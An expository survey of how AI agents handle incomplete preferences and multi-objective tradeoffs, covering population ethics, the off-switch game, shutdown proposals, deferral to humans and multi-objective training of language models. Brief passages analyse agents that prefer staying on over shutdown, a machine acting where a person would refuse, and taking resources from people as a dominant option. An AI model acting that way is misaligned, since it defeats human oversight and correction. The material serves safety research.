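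The remaining possibility is to accept some dominated results. An agent that moves only to something better will miss some gains, and one that picks freely from each menu will sometimes lose. This may be reasonable if the losses are small and nobody is arranging the offers to exploit the agent. Someone who leaves a legal career for music, and years later takes a slightly worse legal job, hasn't necessarily been irrational. The years of music were part of what they got, and they may have learned something about themselves. The agent that swapped A+ for B and then B for A within a minute has no such defence, since it foresaw both offers and got nothing from holding B.

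## AI agents that compare options by dominance alone

Most machine-learning systems maximise a single function, which gives them complete preferences. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not work this way. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time, assesses the risk that criminal defendants pose or controls weapons. He thinks such a system should be able to leave some outcomes unranked, or to assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Either way, the system still needs a way to choose when no option dominates.

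### An argument from population ethics

Eckersley relies on results in population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking of populations can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
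- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives have positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a happy group joins a large enough group of much less happy people, an equal population of the same total size, at a welfare level between the two, is at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

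To see the conflict, let W be a population that meets the quality condition, and suppose welfare levels from 1 to 3 count as very low.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| W | a million people at welfare 100 |
| X | the same million at 101, and a much larger group at 1 |
| Y | as many people as in X, all at 2 |
| Z | as many people as in X, all at 3 |

1. By dominance addition, X is at least as good as W.
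2. By inequality aversion, Y is at least as good as X, provided the added group is large enough.
3. By egalitarian dominance, Z is better than Y.
4. By transitivity, Z is better than W. But the quality condition requires W to be at least as good as Z.

Leaving only W and Z unranked wouldn't help, because the first three steps would still imply that Z is better than W. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle have to be missing. For example, an agent could leave W and Z unranked, leave X and Y unranked, and keep the other two comparisons. It would then never reverse a ranking that a condition requires. A system that learns a complete ranking from human feedback still has to violate one of the conditions.

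The agent might instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, at least one is 1/n or more.

Eckersley writes that an agent that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the deadlock. He admits that none of these is ideal. An agent that assigns each option a probability of being best can also take the most probable one if its lead over the runner-up exceeds some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

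Suppose an agent choosing among A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) and C = (4, 4) thinks the correct weight on the first objective is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A+ then has a 71 per cent probability of being best, and B has 29 per cent. The agent takes A+ if the required margin is 30 percentage points and asks if it is 50. The designer has to supply both the probabilities and the margin, and so takes over the judgement about the tradeoff. The rule also doesn't suit an agent whose incompleteness is assertive, because that agent denies that there is a correct weight to assign probabilities to.

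Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and dominance gives a reason to doubt it. More money or computing power could help with every objective an agent has, so taking these resources from people could dominate leaving people alone, unless one of the objectives counts against it.

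### The assistance game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. They build on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The machine has a proposal, such as refunding a customer immediately, and it can do one of three things:

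- carry out the proposal;
- do nothing, which leaves the status quo in place;
- defer to the person, who either approves the proposal or switches the machine off and keeps the status quo.

Suppose the person has a single utility function, the status quo is worth 0 to her, and the machine thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Acting has an expected value of 1. Deferring to her has an expected value of 1.5, because she will reject the proposal if it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 1.5 − 2e, so it is better than acting only when e is below a quarter. If the machine were certain that the proposal was worth 1, deferring could only make things worse, since she might reject it by mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational person is always at least as good as the alternatives, but that a machine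 has no reason to defer to an error-prone person if it is certain about her utilities.

A person with incomplete preferences can look error-prone to the machine even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose she has two objectives and no fixed weights, and somebody makes her rank each pair of options. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she uses a slightly different weight each time, drawn at random around an average t. If x leads y by Δ₁ on the first objective and by Δ₂ on the second, the probability that she ranks x above y is approximately

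Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ).

τ measures how much her weight varies, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula has the same form as a standard model of someone with one utility function who makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, it gives the following results.

| Pair | Lead on first objective | Lead on second objective | Chance that she favours the first option |
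|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and C | 4.5 | −1.5 | almost 100% |
| A+ and B | 6.5 | −5.5 | 80% |
| A and B | 6 | −6 | 50% |

She always ranks A+ above A, because A+ is better at every weight. But a machine that is certain of her average weights values A+ at 5.5 and B at 5, and treats her occasional choice of B as a mistake. It expects a value of only 5.4 if it asks her, so it takes A+ without asking. Benavoli and colleagues blame the way researchers collect preference data, which usually makes people choose one of two answers and doesn't let them call the answers incomparable.

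Their remedy is to let her say so and to give the machine a separate payoff for each objective. She then approves a proposal only if it dominates the status quo. If she is rational and the machine knows her scores, no other option dominates deferring to her. For example, if the status quo is A and the proposal is A+, she approves it, so deferring is as good as acting.

If the status quo is B and the proposal is A+, however, she keeps B. Deferring and doing nothing both give (2, 8), while acting gives (8.5, 2.5), and neither result dominates the other. The machine may therefore defer, but it may also impose A+ without asking. Deferring to a rational person was optimal in the game with a single utility function, but here it is only admissible. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where one action is strictly better than another, and that otherwise the machine "remains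 undecided, no action is taken".

If taking no action leaves the status quo in place, the undecided machine and the person are both following Bewley's inertia assumption. Once again, whoever determines the status quo settles the tradeoff.

Benavoli and colleagues also claim that nothing dominates deferring to a rational person when the machine is uncertain about her scores, but the payoffs they define allow a counterexample. Suppose the status quo, C, scores (4, 4), and the machine thinks the person is equally likely to score its proposal at (8.5, 2.5) or at (2, 8). Either way, she would find the proposal incomparable with C and keep C, so deferring gives (4, 4). Acting has expected scores of (5.25, 5.25), which are higher on both objectives. A machine that compares expected scores would therefore act even though it knows she would refuse. The proof seems to treat deferring as if it gave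 her the higher of the two scores on each objective, but she has to choose one option and accept both of its scores.

A machine that satisfies negative dominance would not prefer acting in this case, because neither possible result is better than C. But it would not prefer asking her either.

### Missing preferences and random choice

Thornley proposes to keep AI agents willing to shut down by combining incomplete preferences with random choice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the problem this is meant to solve. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent has transitive preferences, plans by reasoning backwards and cares only about what happens, not about whether anyone has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will act on its preferences about being shut down, and many agents would plausibly prefer to stay on because they could then achieve more.

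The agent Thornley proposes has no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, and chooses between them at random. This lack of preference must be a preference gap rather than indifference. An indifferent agent would prefer to stay on as soon as doing so brought a slight gain, whereas an agent with a preference gap can still have no preference.

Random choice suits this purpose because the designers don't want the timing of shutdown to depend on anything the agent values. When an official chooses between a city and a thousand lives, however, the people affected want the choice to reflect what matters. The proposal also requires the preferential gap to persist through a series of choices, which it may not do if trammelling occurs.

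Benavoli and colleagues take the opposite approach and give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the machine's task. This fills the gap in the machine's preferences with a priority rule, like the one that selected B by putting the second objective first.

### Recognising a hard choice

An agent that defers or picks at random only when its options are incomparable must be able to tell when they are. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't do this, and calls this inability the identification problem. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds one option better or the two equal. An agent that uses Pareto optimisation finds the options that no other option dominates, but doesn't learn how those options compare with each other.

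| Weight on the first objective | How the agent ranks A+ and B | Admissible on the raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | incomparable | A+, B and C |
| 0.458 | tied | A+, B and C |
| 0.7 | A+ is better | A+, B and C |

Wang compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other if pleasure from cake is one of the objectives, but nobody finds the choice hard. He also considers measuring how evenly an AI model spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. An even spread doesn't show that a choice is hard, because it can also result from a tie or from ignorance of the facts.

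Wang attributes the problem to the design of AI agents as optimisers, but a simpler explanation is that the agents lack information. The three agents in the table have the same scores and differ only in their weights, so no calculation from the scores alone could tell them apart.

He leaves language models out of the main argument because he thinks they predict text and play the role of a decision-maker without weighing real options. But a language model can still describe a choice as hard, and Benavoli and colleagues note that companies already use such models to decide whether to refund customers. The decision affects the customer whether or not the model weighed any options, so the practical problem also arises for language models.

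According to Wang, the failure to identify hard choices causes three problems for efforts to align AI agents with human values:

- **Blockage:** designers can't give the agent values that have no precise rate of exchange. Even if all ethicists agreed that no single weighting was correct, an agent with one weighting would misrepresent their view.
- **Untrustworthiness:** people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and we would worry about a student who found that decision easy.
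- **Unreliability:** choices are poor evidence of values. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily or may have formed the preference while deciding.

Blockage is the most serious of these because it would remain even if people fully trusted the agent and reported their values with perfect accuracy. Distrust is weaker evidence of a defect, and Wang himself points out that people have long relied on ordinary software that never identifies a choice as hard.

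On unreliability, Wang doubts that adding "incomparable" as a survey answer would work, because most respondents couldn't distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. Leaving the question to experts would make the data unrepresentative. He may be too pessimistic, since Gerasimou's gift-card experiment separated indifference from indecision for some participants without asking them to define either. But participants chose from many overlapping menus and could select several items or none, which takes far more effort than choosing between two answers.

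### The ensemble proposal

Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models with slightly different weights, and letting it prefer one option to another only when every model ranks that option higher. He bases this on an account by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. If one model uses a weight of 0.4 and another uses 0.6, both rank A+ above C, but they rank A+ and B differently. Their rankings of A+ and B would still differ if A+ were improved to (8.6, 2.6), so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test.

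This is the unanimity rule with a finite set of weights, and a choice counts as hard only if the designer includes weights that rank the options differently. An ensemble with weights from 0.47 to 0.53 would rank A+ above B at every weight. It would also rank two options as tied only if their scores were identical, because options with different scores can have equal totals at no more than one weight.

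Which options the ensemble keeps also depends on how the models vote. If each model picks its top-ranked option from the whole menu, the ensemble keeps the E-admissible options, but if the models compare options in pairs, it keeps all the maximal ones. Wang proposes the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

An ensemble that recognises a hard choice still has to make it. Wang calls this the resolution problem. In his sense, an agent resolves a choice only by forming a preference through deliberation that changes the agent itself, as Sartre's student might by committing himself to the war. Tossing a coin or switching to a single reward model would produce a decision without resolving the choice. Wang thinks no existing AI agent can revise its own objectives as people do, because even self-modifying systems follow learning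 rules that people designed for human purposes. He bases this on expert opinion and doesn't claim to prove it.

It would be easy to program an agent to narrow its weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.45 when it faces a hard choice, after which it would consistently prefer B. It is harder to say what would make this narrowing count as deliberation rather than an arbitrary pick with lasting effects. Wang also doubts that we should want agents to resolve hard choices. An agent that can change its objectives may drift away from ours and become harder to interpret, and there may be some tradeoffs that humans should make.

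He supports resolution by suggesting that random choice breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so only an agent that resolves choices could be accountable for them. He concedes that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable at all. In the meantime, the designers who programmed the coin toss can still be held accountable for it.

### Deferring to a person

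An agent that can't resolve a choice could leave it to someone who can. Wang reports that Ruth Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input in all hard choices. How often an agent would stop depends on how it compares options. If two options have random, independent scores on two objectives, there is a 50 per cent chance that one dominates the other. With six objectives the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and with ten to 0.2 per cent. An agent that compared many objectives by dominance alone would ask for input on almost every choice, even easy ones such as whether to prevent the Holocaust or eat cake. It would ask less often if it first applied any limits on the objectives' weights that people could agree on.

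Asking also loses some utility. For a single utility function, Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any such loss, a machine that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even if she is rational. An uncertain machine defers only when it expects her answer to make up for the loss. In the example where the proposal is worth 3 or −1, deferring is worth 0.5 more than acting, so the machine would ask a reliable person only if the loss was no more than 0.5.

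Separate payoffs don't remove the problem. Suppose the status quo is B, the proposal is A+ and asking the person lowers her payoff by 0.1 on each objective. If asked, she would keep B and end up with (1.9, 7.9) instead of (2, 8), so doing nothing dominates deferring to her.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise the machine for sending messages. But answering them takes her time, and a machine that didn't account for this would interrupt her even when her answer made almost no difference.

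An AI agent sometimes has no time to ask a person to decide. Wang argues that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and make it dangerous, and that the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems. He gives no measurements, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres for every second it waits, so doing nothing is not a neutral option.

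People can avoid the delay by choosing a rule in advance. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers. They compared the policies on measures including total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance organs had to travel. The researchers used the simulations to identify the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver without asking anyone. This works when decisions are frequent and similar, but it helps less with a choice that nobody foresaw.

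Asking is most useful when the person has information the machine lacks. If she has settled weights and the machine has only a range for them, from 0.4 to 0.6, her answer about A+ and B narrows that range. If her own preferences are incomplete, she faces the same problem as the machine and may pick arbitrarily, toss a coin or keep the status quo. Her answer can still make the decision legitimate, particularly if she will live with the result. But if she answers A+, the machine shouldn't infer that she prefers it to B, since she might choose B the next day.

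Eckersley warns that people often overlook important ethical principles and can make chains of decisions with bad consequences. A person with incomplete preferences can make such a chain even when each decision is reasonable. Suppose the machine offers her the two swaps of the simple money pump, from A+ to B and then from B to A. With the varying weights described earlier, she would accept the first swap 20% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so she would end up with A about 10% of the time. A machine that kept a record of her answers could warn her before the second swap.

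## How AI systems can be trained before the tradeoff is set

Developers can train an AI system on many weightings of its objectives and let users supply the weights later. The system then doesn't have to ask about every hard choice, and the developers don't have to decide in advance how much each objective counts. But the developers still make other decisions that limit which tradeoffs a user can get.

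### Fixed weights, stored policies and adjustable policies

The usual training method combines all the objectives into one reward with fixed weights. Suppose a system can bring about A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) or C = (4, 4), and its developers set the weight on each objective to 0.5. Training will teach the system to bring about A+, whose weighted total is 5.5, compared with 5 for B and 4 for C. A user whose own weight on the first objective is 0.4 would be better off with B, but the system has only learned to bring about A+.

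| Approach | What the developers train | Result for a user with weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | one policy, at weight 0.5 | A+ |
| Stored policies | one policy for A+ and another for B | B, once the user selects the second policy |
| Weights as an input | one policy, practised at many weights | B |

Keeping a separate policy for every weighting soon takes a lot of storage when each policy is a large language model. It takes less to train one expert model per objective and blend them on request. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a version of this method called Rewarded Soups, which averages the experts' parameters in the proportions the user asks for. The blends get no training of their own, so their quality depends on whether averaging the experts' parameters also averages their behaviour.

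A single policy that takes the weights as an input avoids blending. Researchers used such policies in reinforcement learning well before they applied the idea to language models. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) introduces a variant in which the user supplies the desired result instead of weights. Using records of past attempts at a task, the network learns to predict the action taken at each step from the situation, the scores the agent went on to collect and the number of steps that remained. Even a poor attempt is useful, because it is a correct example of how to get a poor result. After training, the user picks one of the non-dominated results, and the network chooses the actions it associates with that result.

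### Drawing new weights for each example

A system that chooses between language models provides a simple example of training with weights as an input. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, built a router that sends each prompt to one of several models, some of them better and some cheaper. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a prompt and draw a pair of weights at random, one for quality and one for cost, that add up to 1.
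2. Give the prompt and the weights to the router, which assigns a probability to each model, and draw a model from those probabilities.
3. Record the quality and cost of that model's answer, but not what the other models would have done.
4. Calculate the reward, which is the weighted quality minus the weighted cost.
5. Make the same choice more likely if the reward was above the average for the batch, and less likely if it was below.

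When the router is in use, the operator supplies the weights and the router picks the model with the highest probability. Suppose one model has a quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, while another has a quality of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, their rewards are 0.56 and 0.46, so a well-trained router picks the higher-quality model. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.05 and 0.25, so it picks the cheaper one. Its choice changes when the weight on quality is 0.7.

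Wei and colleagues trained the router on five sets of questions. On held-out questions from the same sets, it scored 73.6 per cent on average, compared with 70.9 for always using the largest model and 65.4 for the better of two earlier routers. Both earlier routers need to know how every model would have answered. Raising the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about four fifths, while quality fell gradually. The experiments used recorded answers, and the router balances only quality and cost, not other concerns such as speed.

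### Choosing which weights to practise

Lee and colleagues apply the method to a language model's answers. Their system, MAESTRO, puts the weights into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and adds a short description of each objective. Separate reward models score every answer for harmlessness, helpfulness or humour, and the weighted sum of the scores is the training reward.

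The model's behaviour can vary greatly with the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a user might ask which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists some animals. At equal weights, it also adds advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

Developers have to decide how often to train the model on each weighting, and the best choice depends on the pair of objectives. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly balanced weights, the model learned a good range of tradeoffs between harmlessness and helpfulness but almost none between humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly lopsided weights worked better for humour. An average score can also hide poor results at rare weightings. If a change raises the weighted score by 1 on nine tenths of the weightings and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the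 average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training will favour the change.

MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution of weights as training goes on. It starts with a uniform distribution and alternates between two updates:

- It answers a small batch of prompts under weights from the current distribution, and shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest weighted scores. For this step, it scores each answer relative to the others in the batch, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate.
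- It answers a larger batch under weights from the new distribution, and updates the model to raise the weighted sum of the original scores.

A model can score low at some weights even when it has nothing left to learn there. On the example menu, the best attainable total is 5.25 when the weight on the first objective is 0.458, but 8.5 when the weight is 1. A procedure that looked for low totals would keep returning to 0.458, even if the model already performed perfectly at that weight. Comparing each total with the best attainable one would avoid this, but developers would need to know the best attainable total at each weight.

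Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared MAESTRO with five other methods. One trains a separate model for each weighting. Rewarded Soups blends expert models that were each trained on one objective, while Bone Soups blends experts that were each trained on a lopsided mix of objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores into the prompt, and Panacea builds the weights into the network's layers. The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful prompts. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's results dominate, and the weighted scores come from 11 evenly spaced weightings.

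| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training 11 separate models took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's shared model matched or exceeded their results. Each separate model had only one weighting to learn, so wherever the shared model did better, the separate model can't have reached the best result available to it.

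MAESTRO's advantage was much smaller when the model summarised Reddit posts and had to balance summary quality against faithfulness to the post. Its hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, a difference well within the variation between training runs, and two methods had higher average weighted scores than MAESTRO. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries the same way 44 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so there was little conflict to manage. With a different reward model for summaries, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at every weighting.

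### Training for a set of answers

A model can also keep several tradeoffs available by giving several answers. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a few answers one after another, so that each can differ from those before it. It scores the set by drawing weightings at random, taking the best answer's weighted score under each one, and averaging these scores.

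On the example menu, with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| Set of answers | Average of the highest totals |
|---|---|
| A+ alone, or A+ twice | 5.50 |
| A+ and C | 5.69 |
| A+ and B | 6.76 |
| A+, B and C | 6.76 |

Repeating A+ adds nothing, but adding B helps at every weight below 0.458. Adding C never helps once the set contains both A+ and B. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove in general that a set with the highest possible score contains every answer that is best over some range of weights, provided the set is large enough to hold them all.

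Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues want high scores under a single weighting that they know in advance, so users don't set the weights. They expect a search program to pick the best answer from a large pool. Variety can help even when the weights are known, because a strategy that scores badly at first may improve if training doesn't eliminate it too early. They compared their method with GRPO, a standard training method that rewards single answers under fixed weights. The table shows the best of 30 answers, scored with those weights.

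| Task | Before training | GRPO | Vector Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several paragraphs | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |
| Chains of five linked facts | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.279 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.952 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.593 |

The new method beats GRPO on all four tasks, but on the mazes the untrained model does better than both. Training helped on the mazes only when the model had few attempts. With three attempts, the new method scored 0.512 and the untrained model 0.341. Varied weights don't account for the whole gain over GRPO, since a method that rewards the best of several answers under fixed weights reached 0.802 on the questions about paragraphs and 0.954 on the tool calls.

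The method is less suitable for a system that gives only one answer. On a set of programming problems, it did better than GRPO with several attempts but worse with one. It also did no better than training on a single score when five reward scores for general answers nearly always agreed, which left hardly any tradeoff to cover.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained a model on the mazes with the weights as an input, as MAESTRO does. The model came to ignore the weights and scored 0.205 with both the fixed weights and random ones. Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they rebuilt an earlier method that writes weights into the prompt, although its developers had reported a good range of tradeoffs with a larger model and longer training. Developers therefore need to test whether changing the weights affects the model's answers.

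### Reward models that learn from examples

Many people would struggle to say whether they want an assistant to be 70 or 80 per cent harmless, but they can often say which of two answers they prefer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses such comparisons to adjust a reward model after training. The user supplies pairs of answers and marks the preferred one in each. The reward model infers a standard from these pairs and applies it to new ones.

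For each new answer, the model produces a utility and a confidence score. The difference between two answers' utilities determines the estimated probability that the user prefers the first, and the confidence scores determine the certainty of that estimate. Training penalises high certainty in estimates based on few examples. In the setting Hong and colleagues chose for their main tests, the ideal probability for the answer marked as preferred in the training data is about 92 per cent after one example and 99 per cent after eight.

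Hong and colleagues tested the model on a tradeoff between answering harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones. As they raised the share of examples that favoured answering, the model became better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. In another test, they reversed the preferences in some of the examples and checked whether the same proportion of the model's judgements about moral dilemmas reversed. The two proportions differed by an average of 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64.

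This flexibility requires many examples. On a general test of reward models, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64, while a conventional reward model scored 70.2 per cent with none. The model also learns standards its developers might reject. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it matched those preferences with up to 89 per cent accuracy.

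A reward model only scores answers. To change what an assistant does, someone has to use the scores to select among its answers or to train it further.

### Instructions in words

Most people adjust an AI assistant with ordinary instructions. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust its default behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. For example, a user can ask for blunt criticism, which shifts the balance from tact towards frankness. Neither operators nor users can remove the absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons.

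A request for bluntness doesn't specify how much tact to give up, so the effect depends on how strongly training has made the model respond to such requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, show how to change the strength of that response without retraining. They treat a trained model as already having an implicit weight on the user's stated preference relative to the question itself. Their method generates several answers and scores each one by

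(1 − λ)·L₀ + λ·L₁.

L₀ is the logarithm of the answer's probability when the model sees only the question, and L₁ is the same quantity when the model also sees the preference. At λ = 1 the score uses the model's own balance, and a higher λ gives the preference more weight. One of their examples is a user who wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. With made-up numbers, the scores could look like this:

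| Answer | L₀ | L₁ | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the exercises into a game | −10 | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Study with friends | −12 | −11.5 | −11.5 | −11 |

At λ = 1 the method still selects the game, because that answer was much more likely given the question alone. At λ = 2 it selects studying with friends. Somebody still has to choose λ, and if none of the answers respects the preference, raising λ can't produce one that does.

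### What training still fixes

Changing the weights doesn't change what the objectives measure. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness means a high score from one particular reward model. On one set of prompts, that model gave high scores for refusing harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A user who asked for more harmlessness on those prompts would get more pointless refusals, and no choice of weights would separate these from real caution.

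The model can sometimes apply what it has learned to other objectives. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could also trade humour against helpfulness when only the prompt changed, and its answers covered four to five times the range they had before this training. However, only humour was new, since helpfulness was part of both pairs.

Developers also set the scales the weights apply to. Wei and colleagues' router divides every cost by a set amount and counts anything above that amount as 1. If the amount is one cent, a ten-cent answer counts as no more expensive than a one-cent answer, even for a user who puts nearly all the weight on cost. Doubling the amount would halve the scaled costs of the two models in the earlier example, so the router would switch to the better model at a quality weight of about 0.54 instead of 0.7. Users who kept their weight at 0.6 would then get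 the better model instead of the cheaper one.

Percentages can also mislead because a system that maximises the weighted sum picks the option with the highest total, even when a user who asks for 50 per cent of each objective expects a compromise. On the example menu, it gives B at 45 per cent and A+ at 46 per cent, and never anything in between. A user who wants at least 3 on both objectives needs C, which no weights will select. Lee and colleagues' theoretical guarantee likewise covers only answers that are best under some weighting.

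Reymond and colleagues' networks can reach options like C because the user asks directly for a result of (4, 4). But the user has to know which results are possible, and training must have included similar ones. The fair coin between A+ and B beats C only on average, and it would never give a user at least 3 on both objectives. Reymond and colleagues make a similar point about a hydroelectric plant, whose managers wouldn't want a policy that might completely drain the reservoir, even if it was optimal on average.

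## What changes when the tradeoff is made at deployment

Once a model takes weights as an input, its users can decide between A+ = (8.5, 2.5) and B = (2, 8) when the choice comes up, so its developers no longer have to. A general economic argument for waiting is that a system that learns without anyone's preferences may learn more, and each user can then apply their own. The argument works for users who can rank their options, under conditions that sometimes fail, but a user with incomplete preferences can't use it to decide which option to take.

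### Learning first and choosing afterwards

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks where preferences belong when a person acts on a system's prediction. Developers can build preferences into the training loss, the penalty that training reduces, or they can train the system to give accurate probabilities and let the user apply preferences afterwards.

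Suppose the system estimates the probability q that a patient has pneumonia, and a doctor decides whether to treat. Let F be the loss from a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) and M the loss from a miss (leaving an ill patient untreated). Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)F, and not treating has an expected loss of qM. The doctor should therefore treat when q is at least F/(F + M).

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill. A sharp predictor gives each patient a probability of illness of 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, while a blurred one gives 0.3 or 0.7, also equally often. Both are calibrated, so, for example, 80 per cent of the patients given 0.8 are ill.

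| Doctor's costs | Treats from | With 0.2 or 0.8 | Average cost | With 0.3 or 0.7 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 3, miss 1 | 0.75 | treats at 0.8 | 0.4 | treats nobody | 0.5 |
| False alarm 1, miss 3 | 0.25 | treats at 0.8 | 0.4 | treats everybody | 0.5 |

With the sharp predictor, the doctor who minds false alarms more has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for each patient with a predicted risk of 0.8 and 0.2 for each patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, which averages 0.4. The blurred predictor's estimates never reach this doctor's threshold for treatment, so the doctor misses every ill patient, at an average loss of 0.5. The doctor with the opposite priorities treats everybody when using the blurred predictor, and also has an average loss of 0.5.

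Gans gives conditions under which building in preferences has this blurring effect. In his model, training settles on the predictions that minimise expected loss plus a cost of learning, which reflects limits such as scarce data and computing power. His main condition, the diminishing value of information, is that building in preferences lowers the training benefit of informative predictions more than that of uninformative ones. He also assumes that, of the predictors trained with and without built-in preferences, one is at least as informative as the other. Under these conditions, the contraction theorem implies that training with built-in preferences moves the predictions closer to their average, or at best leaves them unchanged.

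The proof compares the two predictors under both losses. Each predictor does best under its own loss, and adding the two resulting inequalities cancels the costs of learning. The predictor with built-in preferences cannot be the more informative one, because the remaining inequality would then contradict the diminishing-value condition.

The separation theorem also shows that bunching never helps a user who minimises expected cost. At each q, the doctor's lowest cost is the lower of two straight lines, one for treating and one for not treating. Spreading out the values of q therefore lowers the average cost or leaves it unchanged. So every such user does at least as well with preference-free training and their own threshold, and developers don't need to know anyone's costs.

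The guarantee can fail if the user has other information about the case. A sharp predictor that only repeats what a doctor can already see from the symptoms is less useful than a blurred one that adds new information.

### When building preferences in does better

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, provide the main evidence behind the theorem. They trained networks to read chest X-rays and counted pneumonia 99 times as heavily as any other class. With two classes, this weighting turns a probability of 0.2 into an output of 0.96 and a probability of 0.5 into 0.99, so learning to tell these patients apart hardly reduces the loss. Over five runs, training without the weights and applying them afterwards gave a weighted loss 7 per cent lower than training with them. The final classifications of pneumonia were also about 6 per cent better on the weighted measure. For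 enlarged hearts, the loss was 4 per cent lower but the classifications were no better on average, so a user who sees only the classification may gain nothing.

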